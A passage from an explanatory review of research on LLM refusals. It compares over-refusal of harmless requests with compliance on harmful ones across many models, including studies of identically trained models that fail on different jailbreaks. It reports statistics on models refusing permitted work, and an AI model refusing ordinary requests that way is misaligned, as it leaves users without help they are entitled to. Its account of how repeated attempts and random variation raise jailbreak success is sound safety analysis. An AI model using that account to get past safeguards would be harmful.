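Both errors increase only if the first change is negative and the second is positive. This requires d' to fall by more than twice the size of the threshold shift.

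Blank images rarely seem to increase both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Both errors rose in Pixtral-12B, but the small rise in over-refusal could be chance. Zhang and colleagues found a clear fall in d' in some settings, but none of those settings showed a clear increase in both errors.

### Do models that over-refuse answer fewer harmful requests?

Cui and colleagues' comparison of 32 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, is the best-known evidence for a trade-off between models. Refusal rates on harmless and harmful requests had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates ranked the models identically. Even then there were exceptions, such as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo release and one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which both refused 12.7% of the harmless requests although the GPT-4 family was much safer on the harmful ones.

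*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 19 more recent models, tested in May 2026. Each of its 47 protein-design tasks has three versions with different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" one subject to tighter biosecurity controls. Another 15 requests had no legitimate purpose, so any well-trained model should refuse them. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

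| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Across all 19 models, those that refused more of the harmless versions also tended to refuse more of the dual-use versions (rank correlation of about 0.88) and more of the clearly harmful requests (about 0.82). But Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests and very few harmless ones. The correlation therefore describes the models developers have tended to produce, and a model can still refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

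Over-refusal can also rise without any visible gain in safety. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless versions rose from 33% to 77%, while refusals of dual-use and clearly harmful requests were already at 100%. This test would not have shown a gain on harder requests, such as jailbreaks. Every Claude refusal of a clearly harmful request came from a filter, so the table partly compares services rather than models.

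Other recent comparisons disagree. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless borderline ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers in 21 open models. Qwen2.5-7B rarely made either error, refusing 0.8% of harmless OR-Bench requests and giving harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, made both, at rates of 41% and 12%.

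The studies disagree partly because Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, while Cui and colleagues counted refusals. A model that responds to a harmful request with safe advice has neither refused nor given a harmful answer. Several of the 21 models also gave almost no harmful answers, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one can learn essentially nothing about a model's vulnerability from its refusal rate. This is too strong, because with 21 models the true correlation between the two could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

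### Why a correlation between models can mislead

A correlation between models doesn't show what would happen if one model became stricter. Suppose two models both have a threshold (c) of 0, but one has a sensitivity (d') of 3 and the other a sensitivity of 1. The more sensitive model refuses 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while the other refuses 69% and 31%. The more sensitive model makes fewer errors of both kinds, so comparing the two suggests there is no trade-off. Yet making either model stricter would reduce its harmful answers and increase its over-refusal.

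*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models controlling a simulated care robot and found a rank correlation of only −0.10 between over-refusal and safety violations. The paper cites this as evidence that the safer models weren't simply refusing everything. But the correlation was −0.89 within the Claude family and −0.82 within the Gemini family, so in both families the safer models tended to over-refuse more. Different refusal thresholds may explain this pattern, but each family's figure comes from only seven models, and models in the same family also differ in other ways.

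Developers could choose different levels of strictness for different products. This would produce a high correlation across models even if irrelevant changes never moved any model's threshold, so it would also be a mistake to infer such shifts from the correlation alone.

### Does over-refusal predict the direction of a shift?

The blank-image results support neither of two predictions one might make if over-refusing models are simply too strict. The first is that an irrelevant change would make such a model less strict, because it has more room to move in that direction. The second is that its strictness would keep it from changing that way.

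The seven settings that became looser had initial refusal rates of 3.6% to 50.8% on the harmless requests, which falls within the 3.5% to 63.5% range of the ten that became stricter.

The clearest example is two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that started with almost identical refusal rates. The Instruct version refused 50.3% of harmless requests and 96.9% of harmful ones, and the Thinking version refused 50.8% and 97.5%. With the white image, their thresholds shifted about equally far in opposite directions, by +0.52 for Instruct and −0.54 for Thinking.

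Filler text gives a similar result. It clearly loosened InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, which started at 31.5% and 43.6% over-refusal. The settings it made stricter by at least 0.2 started anywhere from 3.5% to 81.4%.

With so few settings, a weak relationship could still exist, but a developer can't use over-refusal to predict whether a blank image will raise or lower a model's refusal rate. High over-refusal doesn't guarantee protection either. MiMo-VL-7B started with a high rate, yet it refused far fewer harmful requests when the white image was added.

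### Identically trained models

Ordinary models differ in their data, training and developers' choices, so comparisons between them mix the effects of all three. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removes most of these differences by using base models with 1 billion parameters from another project, which had pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed.

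The researchers produced 150 models by giving each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They collected 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from every model and calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the randomness of the replies.

| What the two models share | Correlation across jailbreak prompts | Same jailbreak template works best on both |
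|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on the data. Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its weaknesses, because small differences in the calculations build up during training. The resulting models had a correlation of only 0.844.

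A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some requests are easy for every model to refuse and some templates work on nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the average effect of each request and each template from one group of prompts, the correlation fell to 0.42 for models that shared only their data but stayed at 0.95 for models from the same run.

Harmless prompts showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.987, 0.867 and 0.844. Accidents of training therefore also partly determine which harmless requests a model refuses. Over-refusal ranged from 26% to 43% across twelve models with the same pretraining data and safety training.

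The differences between runs were accidental, which fits the claim that refusal relies on irrelevant features. This doesn't prove the claim, because each run could instead have learned its own imperfect representation of harm. The models are also small, and the judge often missed refusals on jailbreak prompts. However, human labels for four of the models also showed a gap between same-run and different-run pairs.

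### Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks behave differently

Across the same twelve models, average rates of answering harmless requests have a correlation of 0.99 with rates of answering plainly harmful ones. A movable threshold would produce this pattern, because a model with a slightly looser threshold would answer more of both.

Across the twelve models, the correlation between answering harmless requests and answering jailbreaks is about 0.40. If a single refusal threshold governed both, the correlation should be much higher. If reliance on irrelevant features caused both errors, it should be negative, because models that refused more harmless requests would also answer more jailbreaks. But the models come from only three pretraining runs, and their jailbreak rates ranged only from 46% to 51%, so 0.40 could easily be chance.

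A larger change in strictness does seem to affect how models respond to jailbreaks. The study also tested OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI released at several stages of training. Refusal rates fell on all three kinds of request between fine-tuning and the next stage, which trains the model on preferred answers.

| Requests | Refused after fine-tuning | Refused after preference training | Fall in z-score |
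|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 44% | 31% | 0.36 |
| Plainly harmful | 85% | 77% | 0.30 |
| Jailbreaks | 75% | 61% | 0.39 |

The similar falls suggest that one training stage lowered strictness overall. A threshold shift can therefore make jailbreaks more successful, but small differences in strictness may be only weak evidence of which of two models is easier to jailbreak.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how strongly each model's refusal signal responds to individual prompts. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers set one model's refusal signal to match that of a model from another run on the same data. This closed about half the gap between the pair's correlation and the correlation for two models from the same run. Average jailbreak success hardly changed, so two models can be equally strict overall and still have different weak points.

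### How variability helps a persistent user

Weak points and random variation matter more when someone can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The average refusal rate doesn't show this risk. One model might always answer the same 2% of harmful requests and refuse the rest, while another might have a 2% chance of answering each request every time it is asked. Both refuse about 98% of requests on a single test, but after 100 attempts at each request, the first has still answered only 2% of them and the second has answered about 87% at least once.

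Irrelevant changes can add to the variability. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and irrelevant changes shift its threshold by +0.4 half the time and −0.4 the other half. The average threshold stays the same, but the chance of an answer falls from 2% to 0.7% in the stricter half and rises to 4.9% in the looser half, averaging 2.8%. Over 100 independent attempts, split evenly between the two, the chance of at least one answer would be about 94%.

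Real attempts are not fully independent, and some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Researchers have used random text noise in such repeated attempts, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a fixed power law.

Variability can help users with harmless requests. If a model has an independent 30% chance of refusing a harmless question each time it is asked, the chance that it refuses twice in a row is only 9%, so a user who is willing to try again will usually get an answer. This randomness makes over-refusal less of a problem but also makes jailbreaks easier, which is a practical reason to measure the two errors separately.

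### What would show that both errors can fall together

The z-score formulas also imply that training reduces both errors only if it raises d' by more than twice the size of any threshold shift. To show that a training method does this, researchers would need to test a model, before and after training, on harmless requests that sound risky and on jailbreaks that the training did not include. Both over-refusal and jailbreak success would have to fall.

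The change would also have to be larger than the random variation between training runs. In the study of identically trained models, varying only the order of the safety-training examples produced a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points in jailbreak success. Two versions of the same small model could therefore differ by as much as 6 points by chance, so a convincing experiment would repeat the training with several seeds.

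The trigger-based fix from Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal but let more harmful requests through. HARC, which links a model's harm and refusal signals, comes closest to fixing both problems. It lowered both jailbreak success and over-refusal on XSTest in the two models tested, although disguised requests still often worked.

Changing the safety data may also help. The study of identically trained models also tested replacement safety data with just as many refusals of harmful prompts but none of the original data's roughly 10,000 refusals of harmless ones. On the main pretraining dataset, the share of jailbreak prompts that avoided a refusal fell from 49% to 25%. Evidently, a model can gain this kind of resistance without being taught to refuse harmless requests. But the new data came from different sources, so the missing refusals may not have caused the improvement. The result would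 also count as a fall in both errors only if over-refusal fell as well.

Cui and colleagues tested defences added to two models after training, and most of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the effect of such defences on over-refusal depends on the model, so a defence that works well on one model may make another refuse too much.

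*TERM* (2026) reports a method that adjusts a model's internal state while it answers. On all three main models tested, it blocked more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than the undefended model or seven other defences. This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two errors. However, the method works while the model is running, so the result doesn't show that training can achieve the same thing.
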